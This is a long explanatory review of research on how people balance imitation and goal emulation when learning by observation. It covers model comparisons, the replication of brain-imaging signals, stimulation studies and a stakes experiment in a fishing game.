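The pattern is very similar in the two studies. Emulation did better when the odds were clear, imitation did better when the odds were unclear and the goal was stable, and neither had a detectable advantage in the remaining blocks. Volatility made little difference when the odds were clear and more when they were unclear. Some of volatility's effect may come from the choice of imitation model. Model 3 builds up values slowly, so after a switch it predicts that people will keep copying outdated choices. If people were instead copying the latest choice, Model 3 would describe them worst in the blocks with the most switches, and emulation would look better by comparison.

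### Would a constant mix do as well?

Charpentier and colleagues present arbitration as an alternative to a constant mix of imitation and emulation, but none of their ten models is a constant mix. Their results show that mixing the two strategies beats using only one, which is expected under either account. They also simulated choices from the arbitration models and found the same effects of past actions and inferred tokens as in people's behaviour, but a constant mix should produce both effects too.

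The response to token uncertainty does not settle the matter either, because emulation favours one choice less strongly at unclear odds even if its share of control stays the same. In the three-choice example, an observer might follow the revised rule with a δ of 0 and inverse temperatures of 5 for emulation and 2 for copying. This observer picks machine B about 71% of the time at clear odds and 45% at unclear odds. If ω stayed at its original 0.72, the figure would still fall to 56%, so more than half of the apparent move towards copying would happen without any change in control.

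The same mechanism can reproduce the reversal in the last table. Suppose an observer knows the goal and is choosing between the best machine and the second-best. The observer always gives emulation 60% of control, with the same inverse temperatures, and both strategies favour the best machine.

| | Clear odds | Unclear odds |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation's probability of picking the better machine | 94% | 73% |
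| Imitation's probability of picking it | 88% | 88% |
| The observer's probability of picking it | 92% | 79% |
| Average advantage of the emulation model | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Emulation describes this observer better when the odds are clear, and imitation does when they are unclear, although the observer never changes strategy. The reversal can therefore arise without arbitration. However, the example covers only one kind of trial and doesn't refit the parameters of the two single-strategy models, as the researchers did. Testing whether a constant mix explains the whole reversal would require fitting it to the real choices.

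That comparison would be simple, because removing emulation reliability from the revised rule leaves a constant ω that depends only on δ. Both models would have the same three parameters, so neither would be more flexible. The most informative trials would be those where the strategies disagree and the odds are equally clear, but the observer's evidence about the goal varies in strength. Arbitration predicts more emulation when the goal is clearer, beyond the effect of the stronger preference that a clearer goal produces by itself.

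Arbitration could be hard to tell apart from a constant mix, though. By the earlier estimate, imitation and emulation lead to different choices on about one playing trial in nine while the goal is stable, or about nine of a person's 80. ω can move by at most 25 percentage points, so it is never more than about 12 points from the middle of its range. On those nine trials, arbitration and a constant mix would differ by about one choice per person. Goal switches would add more of these trials, but 30 people might still be too few to separate the two accounts clearly.

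Levy and colleagues did fit constant mixtures in their fishing game, which they loosely adapted from the token task. Of their seven models, those that combined emulation with one-step imitation fit best, and in the simplest of these ω was the same on every trial. But they didn't test a rule based on reliability, whereas the 2020 study tested such a rule but not a constant mixture. Their game also didn't vary how clear the odds were from block to block, which removes the main source of variation in emulation reliability.

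Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) directly compared a fixed mixture with dynamic arbitration for a different pair of strategies. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, they studied how people combine what they learn from their own rewards with what they infer from watching someone else. On each trial of the online task, participants watched a player choose between two boxes that gave out coloured tokens, then chose a token colour themselves and saw the reward it gave. The researchers fitted both models, each with six parameters, and compared them using the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC). Like the BIC, the AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better.

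| | Fixed mixture | Dynamic arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| AIC, 126 people | 191.0 | 191.2 |
| AIC, 493 people | 186.0 | 187.1 |
| Held-out accuracy, 126 people | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| Held-out accuracy, 493 people | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| Share of people best described, 126 people | 11% | 21% |
| Share of people best described, 493 people | 32% | 27% |

On average, the models performed almost equally well, even though the method can tell them apart. In tests, it always correctly identified which model had generated simulated data. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues concluded that some people arbitrate between the strategies, some use a constant mix, some rely on a single strategy, and some do not learn at all.

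Their data also show that a constant mix can look much like arbitration. People in the fixed-mixture group relied less on observation when the other player's choices were harder to interpret, much as people in the arbitration group did. The arbitration group differed mainly in responding more strongly to uncertainty about their own rewards, which has no counterpart in the token task.

The closest test on the token task comes from Wu, Oh and colleagues, who fitted both fixed and dynamic mixtures to the choices of 943 people and then of another 352. They grouped participants by how well each model described their choices, using measures that included how much better the dynamic model fit than the fixed one. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* reports four groups: people who did not learn, people who imitated, people who emulated and people who mixed the two. Within the last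 group, the sorting did not separate people who kept a constant mix from those who adjusted it from trial to trial.

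## What the brain signals show

A constant mix of copying and goal inference might fit people's choices in the token task nearly as well as arbitration does. Brain scans are a second kind of evidence, because if people adjust the balance between the two strategies from trial to trial, activity somewhere in the brain should track the quantity that sets that balance. Charpentier and colleagues scanned both groups of 30 to look for such a signal, and for signals of the learning that each strategy requires.

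### How the test worked

The researchers used model-based fMRI, with quantities from the original arbitration rule (Model 7). The main ones were:

- emulation reliability and imitation reliability
- the difference between the two
- the goal update, or how much a choice by the demonstrator changes the observer's beliefs about which colour is valuable, measured by the KL divergence
- the value of the machine that the observer chose.

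For each region, the researchers averaged the effect across people and divided it by its standard error to get a t-value. With 30 people, t has to exceed about 1.70 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and about 2.05 in a two-sided test.

If one of the eight regions responded significantly to a quantity in Study 1, the researchers predicted the same response in Study 2. They also searched the whole brain in Study 1 and saved some of the clusters they found as extra regions to test in Study 2. A result replicated if it was significant again in the same region and direction.

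The eight regions were better suited to detecting emulation signals than imitation signals. The researchers expected imitation signals in premotor, inferior parietal and dorsolateral prefrontal areas, but chose none of the eight to cover them. They also left out the frontopolar cortex, which they expected to take part in arbitration. Only the whole-brain search could have picked up signals in these areas.

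### What held and what did not

| Quantity | Region | t, Study 1 | t, Study 2 | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation reliability | Right vlPFC | 3.50 | 2.62 | Yes |
| Emulation reliability | Left TPJ | 1.72 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Emulation reliability | Right TPJ | 2.46 | 0.96 | No |
| Goal update | dmPFC | 2.84 | 2.52 | Yes |
| Goal update | Pre-SMA | 3.62 | 3.91 | Yes |
| Goal update | Dorsal striatum | 1.99 | 2.15 | Yes |
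| Difference in reliability | Left TPJ | 2.10 | 2.63 | Yes |
| Difference in reliability | dmPFC | 2.37 | 2.31 | Yes |
| Difference in reliability | Right TPJ | 2.56 | Not significant | No |
| Difference in reliability | Right vlPFC | 2.86 | Not significant | No |
| Value of the chosen machine | Medial orbitofrontal cortex | 2.16 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Value of the chosen machine | Pre-SMA | −2.74 | −3.38 | Yes |
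| Imitation reliability | Medial orbitofrontal cortex | 3.67 | Below 1.49 | No |

The goal update gave the most consistent results. Its effects replicated in all three regions and in all six clusters from the whole-brain search, which included the anterior insula and the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides. Gonzalez and Chang cite an estimate that brain-imaging studies typically have about an 8% chance of detecting a real effect. At that rate, this many results would almost never replicate, so these studies must have been much more sensitive to this signal.

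Earlier work on planning and habit had pointed to the vlPFC as a place where the brain compares two strategies, but the signal for the difference in reliability between imitation and emulation did not replicate there. The signal for the reliability of emulation alone did replicate in the right vlPFC.

### The failure that changed the model

The effect of imitation reliability did not appear in Study 2, although it had produced the largest t-value of any region in Study 1. In Study 1 it had also appeared in a cluster that passed whole-brain correction, and it would have remained significant after correction for the eight regions, with a P-value of about 0.008.

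The signal may still be real. Results that stand out in a small study tend to be overestimates. If the real effect were half as large as it looked in Study 1, Study 2 would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it.

Two other results counted against the imitation half of the model. The brain signals for the difference in copied values between machines did not replicate well. When Charpentier and colleagues split the reliability difference into its two parts, they found that activity rose with emulation reliability but did not dependably show the fall with imitation reliability expected of a region that compares the two.

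The researchers therefore switched to one-step imitation and made the arbitration weight depend only on the reliability of emulation. They present this as an example of brain data improving a psychological theory.

People's choices support the first change, but the evidence for the second is weaker. A scan can easily miss a quantity that people use. The imitation reliability score was also based on the assumption that people build up a value for each machine. If they instead copied the latest choice, the score measured the wrong thing, and its failure is only weak evidence about whether people keep track of how well copying works.

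### Signals for copying the latest choice

For the reanalysis, Charpentier and colleagues scored each observed choice as 1 if the demonstrator repeated their latest choice, −1 if they switched to another machine although the earlier one was available, and 0 if the earlier one was blocked. Activity in the pre-SMA was higher when the demonstrator switched, with t-values of 2.78 and 2.14. When the researchers looked for effects common to both studies, they also found this signal in the supplementary motor area, the left motor cortex, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex on both sides. They had originally expected to find signals of imitation in most of these areas.

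Switches and goal updates often coincide (their correlation was about 0.35), since a demonstrator with a new goal tends to choose a different machine. The researchers therefore entered both measures in the same analysis to identify the brain activity related to each one separately. Both were related to activity in the pre-SMA region, but their clusters did not overlap, and the goal-update cluster lay further forward. This suggests that observers keep information for both strategies at the same time, whichever one they use.

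When the demonstrator switches, an observer who expected the latest choice again has made a wrong prediction. Counting these errors would show how reliable one-step imitation is. The switch signal in the scans could therefore contribute to a reliability score for copying, but the one-sided rule does not include such a score.

Charpentier and colleagues then compared how well the old and new analyses explained the scans. They used the exceedance probability, which is the probability that one model is the best description for more people than its rival. A value of 0.5 would favour neither model. Averaged over the brain's grey matter, the value for the new analysis was 0.861 in Study 1 and 0.946 in Study 2.

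These figures do not mean that the new analysis explains 86% or 95% of brain activity, or that those percentages of people copy the latest choice. The analyses also differ in more than how they model imitation. For example, the new one marks trials on which the demonstrator's latest choice was blocked, and those trials activated many regions, including visual areas at the back of the brain. Marking these trials could account for some of the new analysis's advantage.

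### How strong the statistics are

The reported P-values for replicated results are one-sided. For example, the effect of emulation reliability in the left TPJ in Study 2 has a t of 1.96 and a reported P of 0.030. A two-sided test would give 0.060, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. One-sided tests are reasonable in Study 2, because Study 1 had already fixed the direction. They are harder to defend in Study 1, where the researchers accepted effects in either direction, which raises the false-positive rate for each region from 5% towards 10%.

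With two-sided tests, the right vlPFC result for emulation reliability remains significant in both studies, as do the goal updates in the dmPFC and pre-SMA. The left TPJ result for emulation reliability is not significant in either study, and the dorsal striatum result is not significant in Study 1. For the failed imitation signal, the researchers report P-values above 0.15 for t-values below 1.49, which matches a two-sided test. A one-sided P-value could have been as low as about 0.07. In the reanalysis, they describe the right TPJ as showing a trend at P = 0.055, so the difference between the results that held and those that failed is less clear than it looks.

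Study 1 did not correct for testing eight regions. If the regions are independent, the chance of at least one false positive for any one quantity is 34%, or 57% if effects in both directions count. Study 2 greatly reduces this risk, since the chance that at least one of the eight regions passes both studies by luck is only 2% to 4%.

Requiring a result to pass twice can also exaggerate differences between regions. Pooling the published averages for all 60 people gives t-values for emulation reliability of about 4.3 in the right vlPFC, 2.6 in the left TPJ and 2.3 in the right TPJ. The two TPJ values are close, so there is little reason to think that only the left TPJ matters. Only the vlPFC result would survive correction for testing eight regions.

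The results of the reanalysis deserve less weight than the predicted ones. The revised model came after both sets of scans, so its signals were not predicted beforehand. Finding them in both studies does show that they are not specific to one group of participants. Charpentier and colleagues call this part exploratory, and the combined maps have the same label on NeuroVault. The emulation signals from the reanalysis add no independent support, because it used the same scans and the same formula for emulation reliability.

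### Surprise, difficulty and control

Even a solid match between a brain signal and a quantity leaves open what the signal is for. In this task, the goal update is mathematically the same as surprise. Because the demonstrator never errs, Bayesian updating gives:

KL divergence = log₂(1 / probability the observer gave to the demonstrator's choice)

If all three colours are equally likely, the observer gives a choice that rules out green a probability of 2/3, so seeing that choice produces an update of 0.58 bits. In the earlier example where the goal switched to blue, the observer had given the choice a probability of only 0.005, so the update is 7.6 bits, 13 times as large. The measure is therefore large mainly when the demonstrator's choice contradicts what the observer believed.

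A region that responds to unexpected actions would follow this measure just as well as a region that revises beliefs about goals. Gonzalez and Chang describe the measure as surprise, and associate the regions that follow it with the salience network, which responds to events that stand out. *Dissociating dynamic probability and predictability in observed actions* (2014) reports that the dmPFC and anterior insula responded when observed actions were hard to predict, although nobody had asked participants to predict anything. A demonstrator who occasionally made mistakes would help separate the two explanations, because a surprising choice might then be a slip and would change the observer's beliefs about goals less.

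Emulation reliability has a similar problem, because it is highest when the odds are clear and the task is easy. The vlPFC and TPJ were more active when reliability was high, so their activity cannot simply reflect effort. But it could reflect confidence, or the sight of a machine with one dominant colour. Parts of the TPJ also belong to a network that tends to be more active when a task is less demanding. Researchers could test these explanations by analysing only the blocks with clear odds, where reliability still varies with how much the observer knows about the goal.

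The largest gap in this evidence is that the brain could track reliability without using it to divide control between imitation and emulation. The model computes emulation reliability from the odds and the demonstrator's choices alone, so it predicts the same signal for someone who always imitates as for someone who always emulates. Someone who uses a constant mix of the two could also have this signal, as confidence about which machine is best. The scans therefore add nothing to the behavioural evidence on whether people arbitrate between the strategies or use a constant mix.

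In a later description, Morishita and Suzuki write that the ventral prefrontal cortex has been shown to control the weights given to the two strategies, but the scans show only a correlation. Charpentier and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the regions may act as a hub that combines information from both strategies. Evidence for control would have to show, for instance, that people with a stronger vlPFC signal shift their strategy more, or that disrupting the region stops them from shifting.

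### Is this planning and habit under another name?

Emulation resembles planning, and copying resembles habit. Since the same part of the vlPFC appeared in research on those two, the token task might have rediscovered an old result with a demonstrator added. Charpentier and colleagues reject this for four reasons:

- Habit-like, model-free learning needs rewards, and observers never saw any. One-step imitation repeats an action without learning a value for it.
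- Planning does not normally involve working out someone else's hidden goal.
- Studies of planning do not typically find activity in the TPJ, which people use to think about other minds.
- The premotor and parietal areas linked to copying do not match those linked to either planning or habit.

The first two reasons are convincing about what the strategies compute. However, once the observer has inferred the goal, choosing a machine from the known odds is ordinary planning, and the reliability score depends on the values this planning produces. The vlPFC could therefore serve the same function in both kinds of experiment. The researchers also consider this possible, and speculate that the region may arbitrate between many kinds of strategies.

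The other two reasons depend on the weaker brain results. The TPJ signal for emulation reliability is only just significant, and the premotor and parietal signals come from the exploratory analysis. The TPJ also responds when people redirect their attention, so it is not exclusively social. The studies never had observers work out the valuable colour from something other than a person's choices, such as written clues. If the TPJ signal also appeared in that version of the task, it would have little to do with other minds. No one did both kinds of task, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the vlPFC signals are the same.

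### Stimulation and connectivity

In 2020, Caltech reported that Charpentier wanted to study how the regions interact (their functional connectivity). The existing scans would be enough for this, but no such analysis of the token task appears to have been published, and there appears to be no newer scanning study that uses the task. The abstract of a US research grant, *Neuro-computational mechanisms of social learning and variation along psychiatric symptom dimensions*, describes plans to scan autistic people and a comparison group during several social learning tasks, including an observational one.

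The closest causal evidence is still the magnetic stimulation experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which pulses made people worse at learning from a skilled demonstrator's choices. The stimulated spot is about 15 millimetres from the centre of the pre-SMA region in the token studies and about 29 millimetres from the centre of the dmPFC region. The region names are little help in comparing locations across studies, because different researchers call the same area pre-SMA, dmPFC or dorsal anterior cingulate.

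The pulses had no detectable effect on how often people copied the demonstrator's latest choice. They did affect learning that builds up over several trials, which is closer to action-value imitation than to one-step imitation. This doesn't support the idea that the pre-SMA's switch signal drives copying of the latest choice, but it doesn't rule it out either, given the distance between the two spots.

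In the model that best explained the results, observers learn how predictable each demonstrator is and learn faster from the choices of more predictable ones. The pulses disrupted the learning about predictability. Predictability is very similar to the imitation reliability score that Charpentier and colleagues dropped, since both are high when the demonstrator does what the observer expects. Tracking predictability was useful in the stimulation experiment because the demonstrators differed in skill, whereas the demonstrator in the token task was always right. Imitation reliability may therefore matter mainly when observers have reason to doubt the person they are watching.

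Kang and colleagues conclude that the area matters for learning from choices but not from rewards. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Although stimulation significantly impaired learning from choices and not learning from rewards, its effect did not differ significantly between conditions. The drop in how well people predicted the skilled demonstrator had a P-value of 0.018 but a Bayes factor of 0.78, which is slight evidence for no effect.

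The closest experiment for the TPJ is *Online HD-tRNS Over the Right Temporoparietal Junction Modulates Social Inference* (2025). Participants coordinated their movements with a virtual partner that adapted to them, while a weak, randomly varying current stimulated the right TPJ. Over repeated sessions, they came to see a covertly competitive partner as less cooperative and less human. The stimulation did not change how well they coordinated. This supports a role for the TPJ in judging intentions, but participants never had to choose between copying someone's actions and pursuing that person's goal. The vlPFC, which has the strongest reliability signal, has not been tested even in this way during observational learning.

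### Recordings from single neurons

Scans average over very many neurons, so recordings from individual cells can show more directly what a region represents. In *Observational learning computations in neurons of the human anterior cingulate cortex* (2016), people watched others play a card game. Neurons in the rostral cingulate cortex signalled the expected value of an observed choice and then the prediction error when the outcome appeared, but neurons in the amygdala and the rostromedial prefrontal cortex did not. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* also links the rostral cingulate, among other areas, to emulation reliability. However, participants in the card game study could see the players' outcomes, so the recordings are evidence about vicarious reward learning, not about inferring goals.

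Recordings from monkeys come closer to emulation. *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* describes an experiment by Grabenhorst and collaborators in which two monkeys faced each other across a touch screen and took turns choosing between objects. Some amygdala neurons compared the objects' values and converted the result into a simulation of the partner's choice. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* adds that the amygdala encoded values the same way whether the monkey learned them from its partner or from its own experience. The amygdala was not among the eight regions in the token studies. Simulating a partner's choice is part of emulation, but the monkeys did not have to detect a change in the partner's goal.

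Other recordings cast doubt on the idea that the premotor and parietal signals are a mirror system for imitation. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) recorded from two people with paralysis who had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex and the superior parietal lobule. Motor cortex neurons responded strongly when the participants intended a hand movement, but this activity overlapped only weakly with the activity when they watched the same movement. The overlap was much greater in the parietal neurons.

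A brain-scanning study, *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation* (2023), suggests the same. People learned sequences of actions by watching a hand, by watching a matched video without one, or by reading instructions. When they later carried out the actions, frontal and parietal activity did not differ between those learned from the hand and those learned in other ways. In the token task, when the demonstrator switched choices, observers also saw a different button press and a different machine respond. The switch signal may therefore reflect attention to a changed movement as much as preparation to copy a new choice.

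## Whether people weigh effort and reward when they choose a strategy

People in the token task copied more when the machines' odds were unclear. The reliability rule is one explanation, but unclear odds also made emulation less profitable. People would behave in much the same way if they found emulation tiring and used it only when it earned enough to be worth the effort. On this cost-benefit account, an observer emulates when:

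value of the reward × (chance of getting it by emulating − chance of getting it by imitating) > cost of the effort

Making the valuable tokens worth more can distinguish the two accounts. If each is worth ten times as much, the left-hand side becomes ten times as large, so people should emulate more. Emulation reliability does not change, because it depends on each machine's chance of giving a valuable token, not on the token's value.

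### Higher stakes and planning

The idea that people weigh effort against reward comes from research on how people learn from their own rewards, where planning appears to take more effort than habit. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment in which people sometimes had to hold two numbers in mind while playing a game. On those trials they relied on habit and showed almost no planning. Held (2025) lists time, stress and larger outcomes among the other influences on the balance between planning and habit.

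Many of these experiments use a two-step game. In the standard version, players first choose one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's usual planet the rest of the time. The player then picks an alien on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the first ship flies to the second ship's usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who relies on habit picks the first ship again, because that choice led to a reward. A player who plans picks the second ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet.

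Planning earns almost nothing extra in this version. Among 197 players, the correlation between planning and winnings was only 0.10. The researchers therefore built a version in which each ship always reaches the same planet and players start from one of two different pairs of ships. A player who plans can apply what they learned with one pair to the other, but a player relying on habit has to learn each pair separately. In the new version, the correlation was 0.55 among 184 players. People also planned more, although *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) cautions that other features, such as the possibility of losing points, could have caused the increase.

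In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) then raised the stakes on some trials, using a cue to tell players that rewards would be five times as large. In the version of the game where planning earned more rewards, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 to 0.87 when the stakes were high (p = 0.002). In the standard version it rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the average change was not significant (p = 0.63). Higher stakes made choices less random in both versions, so players of the standard game had noticed the change.

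This pattern is hard to explain by reliability, because larger rewards do not make either system's predictions more accurate. It also suggests that people do more than try harder whenever money is at stake. But working out the benefit of planning before every choice would take much of the effort that people want to avoid. Kool and colleagues suggest that people instead remember roughly how much reward they got from each strategy in a given setting, and subtract a fixed amount for the effort of planning.

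### When emulation earns more

Stakes should affect social learning only where learners earn more by emulating than by copying. Levy and colleagues therefore first simulated learners that used one strategy throughout. They varied how often the goal changed, how clear the odds were and how the learners updated their beliefs or values. For each combination, they ran 250 simulated studies of 150 trials and compared the earnings.

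Emulation's advantage grew as the odds became clearer. Its advantage over action-value imitation, which keeps a running score of the demonstrator's choices, was largest when the goal changed at a moderate rate. When the goal rarely changes, imitators have time to learn the right choices from that score, and when the goal changes constantly, neither strategy can track it.

As the goal changed more often, emulation's advantage over one-step imitation only shrank. This is probably because emulation combines evidence across several choices, which helps most when those choices served the same goal. If the goal changes almost every time, only the latest choice is useful evidence, and one-step imitation already uses it.

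This weakens the case for expecting more emulation in the token task's volatile blocks. If the alternative is one-step imitation, people who weigh effort against reward should emulate less in those blocks, because copying loses less reward there. The apparent shift towards emulation came from comparing it with action-value imitation, so it cannot show that people responded to reward.

### The fishing game

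Levy and colleagues' fishing game had three boats and three kinds of fish. Each boat mostly caught one kind and occasionally caught another. Only one kind was valuable at a time, and the valuable kind changed every six or seven trials. As in the token task, only two of the three options were available at a time, players knew the odds, and the demonstrator (a simulated "mentor") always made the better choice. Players saw each catch but learned their earnings only at the end of a block.

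Players completed eight blocks of 17 trials, watching on about 65% of trials and choosing on the rest. Every other block was a "festival", during which valuable fish earned ten times as much. A pink frame and festival icons marked these blocks, and players answered a comprehension question about what the fish were worth.

Each block opened with three observations and a diagnostic choice:

1. The mentor picked a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish over a boat with no chance.
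2. The mentor picked a boat with an 80% chance over a boat with no chance.
3. The mentor again picked the 20% boat over the boat with no chance.
4. The player chose between the 20% boat and the 80% boat.

Emulation favours the 80% boat. Both forms of imitation favour the 20% boat, whatever the learning rate.

The researchers recruited 300 people online and preregistered the main analysis. They excluded 25 for very low accuracy and 44 for repeatedly failing the comprehension questions, and lost another five people's data to a server fault. That left 226, slightly fewer than the 240 they wanted for a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their pilot study. Including the excluded players did not change the pattern of results.

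### What the players did

Levy and colleagues fitted seven models. Their version of one-step imitation guesses if the boat the mentor has just chosen is unavailable, so it has a shorter memory than the version in the token studies. In two of the mixture models, the arbitration weight, ω, can differ between high and low stakes. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | iBIC |
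|---|---|---|
| 1. Emulation | 7,194 | 15,102 |
| 2. Action-value imitation | 7,568 | 15,961 |
| 3. One-step imitation | 8,182 | 16,671 |
| 4. Emulation and action-value imitation, one ω | 7,050 | 15,106 |
| 5. Emulation and action-value imitation, ω depends on stakes | 7,043 | 15,209 |
| 6. Emulation and one-step imitation, one ω | 6,831 | 14,670 |
| 7. Emulation and one-step imitation, ω depends on stakes | 6,809 | 14,795 |

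As in the token studies, a mixture of emulation and one-step imitation described the data best. Letting ω depend on the stakes improved the raw fit slightly but made the iBIC worse by 125. In Model 7, the estimated ω was also almost the same at low stakes (0.64) and high stakes (0.63).

The sizes of the gaps between models may be unreliable. If players chose on six trials in each block, each made 48 choices, and a model of random guessing would have an iBIC of about 15,040. Only Models 6 and 7 have a lower iBIC, which means a better fit. The one-step model is equivalent to random guessing when its inverse temperature is 0, so its iBIC should never be much higher. Its poor score suggests that the fitting method missed the best parameters or that the published figures include more than the fit to these choices.

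The results of the diagnostic trials do not depend on model fitting, so they are better evidence about the effect of stakes. Players made the choice that emulation favours 62% of the time on average, and the median player did so 75% of the time. Stakes had no detectable effect on these choices (p = 0.842). The estimate and its standard error imply that high stakes multiplied the odds of an emulation choice by 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.77 to 1.24. Starting from 62%, that interval covers anything from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about five. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

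### Why the stakes may not have mattered

Levy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that emulation took little effort in this game. Planning is hard partly because people have to learn how the environment works and then use that knowledge. Here, players could see the boats' odds and only had to infer which of three fish was valuable.

The payments give a rough idea of what "little effort" would mean. The maximum bonus was $3.50. If a perfect score earned all of it, a valuable fish was worth about 1.3 cents in an ordinary block and 13 cents during a festival. On a diagnostic trial, emulating raised the chance of catching one by 60 percentage points, which was worth about 0.8 cents or 8 cents. Stakes should change a person's strategy on that trial only if they would give up more than 0.8 cents, but less than 8, to avoid the effort. Someone who finds emulation easier than that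 will emulate in both conditions, and someone who finds it harder will copy in both. (Working out the goal can also help on later trials, so the real benefits were somewhat larger.)

Most players chose the 80% boat, so choosing it probably took them little effort. The others may have copied for reasons that money could not change. Levy and colleagues suggest that players sometimes lost concentration or could not make sense of the mentor's choices, and copied the most recent one instead.

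The stakes may also have been too weak, although their ratio was large enough, since a fivefold difference increased planning in the planning experiment. In that experiment, the stakes changed from trial to trial and a cue announced them each time. Players' choices became less random, which showed that they had noticed the stakes. In the fishing game, the stakes stayed the same for 17 trials, so players had time to stop noticing them. The fishing models used a single inverse temperature for both conditions, so they can't show whether the stakes affected how random players' choices were. The goal also changed too often. The researchers chose the rate of change to give emulation a large advantage, and it is close to the rate that maximizes emulation's advantage over action-value imitation. But players seem to have used one-step copying, and emulation would have been more profitable relative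 to that if the goal had changed less often.

Players in the fishing game also had little chance to discover that emulation was worthwhile. Kool and colleagues propose that people learn a strategy's value from the rewards it earns, so they would need to see those rewards. Players in the two-step game saw a reward after every trial, whereas players in the fishing game saw eight totals, each combining the results of both strategies.

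Alternatively, each person may use a fixed mixture of the two strategies. The best model describes this, but the results fit the reliability rule equally well. Every block opened with the same sequence, so players had nearly the same evidence about the goal on every diagnostic trial. Emulation should therefore have been about equally reliable at high and low stakes, so the rule also predicts no difference between them.

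Levy and colleagues also consider whether people might weigh costs and benefits only when they learn from their own rewards, but find this less plausible. In partial support, they cite the study of learning from experience and observation by Charpentier, Wu and colleagues as showing that the size of rewards does not affect the balance between the two. That holds for only one measure, how much reward sizes varied within a block, which made no detectable difference. But after a reward of more than 25 points, people relied clearly more on their own experience and less on observation, in both the group of 126 and the group of 493. They had already received that reward when they made their next choice, so this is not an effect of stakes either. A large reward may simply make the option that produced it more attractive.

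### Is emulation really the harder strategy?

The cost-benefit account assumes that inferring a goal takes more effort than copying. Levy and colleagues describe two lines of research that challenge this assumption. According to the first, people automatically keep track of what others think, even when it is irrelevant to the task. Researchers dispute how robust this evidence is, and much of it concerns what other people see or believe rather than which of three things they want. Still, the evidence makes it plausible that a simple inference about a goal could take almost no effort.

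The other line of research, the older work on apes, treats exact copying as a human speciality and so perhaps as the more demanding skill. Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu, in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, trace part of the difficulty to the correspondence problem: a learner who sees an unfamiliar movement has to work out which movements of their own body would match it. This makes it harder to copy a dance or a knot, but hardly affects copying someone who presses a button to select a boat. Familiar movements may be easy to copy too. *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* describes a well-replicated finding that people start an action faster while watching someone else do something similar.

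Froese and Leavens add that whether exact copying is harder than emulation depends on what we assume observers perceive. If observers see only movements and results, copying should be easier, because the demonstrator has already shown them a method and an emulator has to devise another. The research on apes therefore gives little reason to think that copying a choice is harder than inferring a goal.

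In *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022) replace the contrast between imitation and emulation with a range of strategies. Learners can copy actions, infer how valuable those actions are, or infer the beliefs and rewards behind them. Each successive strategy is harder but more flexible. Uchiyama and colleagues express these strategies as formulas, in which ∝ means "is proportional to". The last column applies the formulas to the newcomer whose neighbour walks to the station by the main road on a wet day.

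| What the learner takes from the demonstrator | Formula | What the newcomer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | P(own action) ∝ P(other's action) | Take the main road |
| Values | P(value given action) ∝ P(action given value) × P(value) | The main road is the better route |
| Beliefs and rewards | P(beliefs and rewards given action) ∝ P(action given beliefs and rewards) × P(beliefs and rewards) | The neighbour wants clean shoes and thinks the park is muddy |

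If the council paves the park path, only the last conclusion gives the newcomer a reason to change route. It is also the hardest to reach, because many combinations of beliefs and rewards could explain the same walk.

Emulation in the token task and the fishing game doesn't fit neatly into one row. Uchiyama and colleagues class emulation as inferring values, but the observer in these games infers which reward the demonstrator wants and combines that with the odds. This matches the last row, except that the observer already knows the odds. In Collette and colleagues' food experiment, observers instead knew the demonstrator's tastes.

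Hiding part of this information would make emulation much harder. Players might be told only that each boat catches one type of fish 80% of the time, another 20% of the time and the third never, and that no two boats are equally good for the same fish. The odds could then be arranged in 12 ways, so with three possible goals, a player would have to consider 36 combinations instead of three. Levy and colleagues similarly propose making the goal more complex or the boats' odds less obvious. If high stakes increased emulation only in the harder version, that would be good evidence that people weigh the effort of emulating against the reward.

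Wu, Vélez and Cushman also argue that people can convert one kind of knowledge into another, which would make copying more valuable than it seems. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with simulated learners in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*. The learners searched a walled grid of 100 squares for rewards, first alongside an expert for ten rounds and then alone for ten more. None of them inferred what the expert wanted or believed. Some favoured moves that brought them closer to the expert, and others raised the value they assigned to moves they saw the expert make.

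With the expert present, all of these learners earned more than the best learner without one. After the expert left, learners that had followed it but could not plan did worse than habit learners that had never had an expert. Learners that had followed it and could plan kept improving, ended up with a more expert-like picture of the grid than solo planners did, and recovered when the researchers swapped two of the rewards, a change that simple copying could not handle. Following the expert had led them through useful parts of the grid, and they learned the layout from their own experience.

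If people learn this way, inferring goals has less of an advantage over copying, so they have less reason to make the extra effort. But the learners in Keßler and colleagues' simulations received their own rewards throughout. Players in the fishing game did not find out what their individual choices had earned, so copying could not lead them to the valuable fish in the same way.

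## Why people differ in the strategies they use

Higher stakes had no detectable effect in the fishing game, but the players differed widely. On the diagnostic trials, the mean rate of emulation was well below the median, which suggests that a minority of players rarely emulated. Finding out how such people differ from the rest requires far more participants than the 30 in each brain-imaging study.

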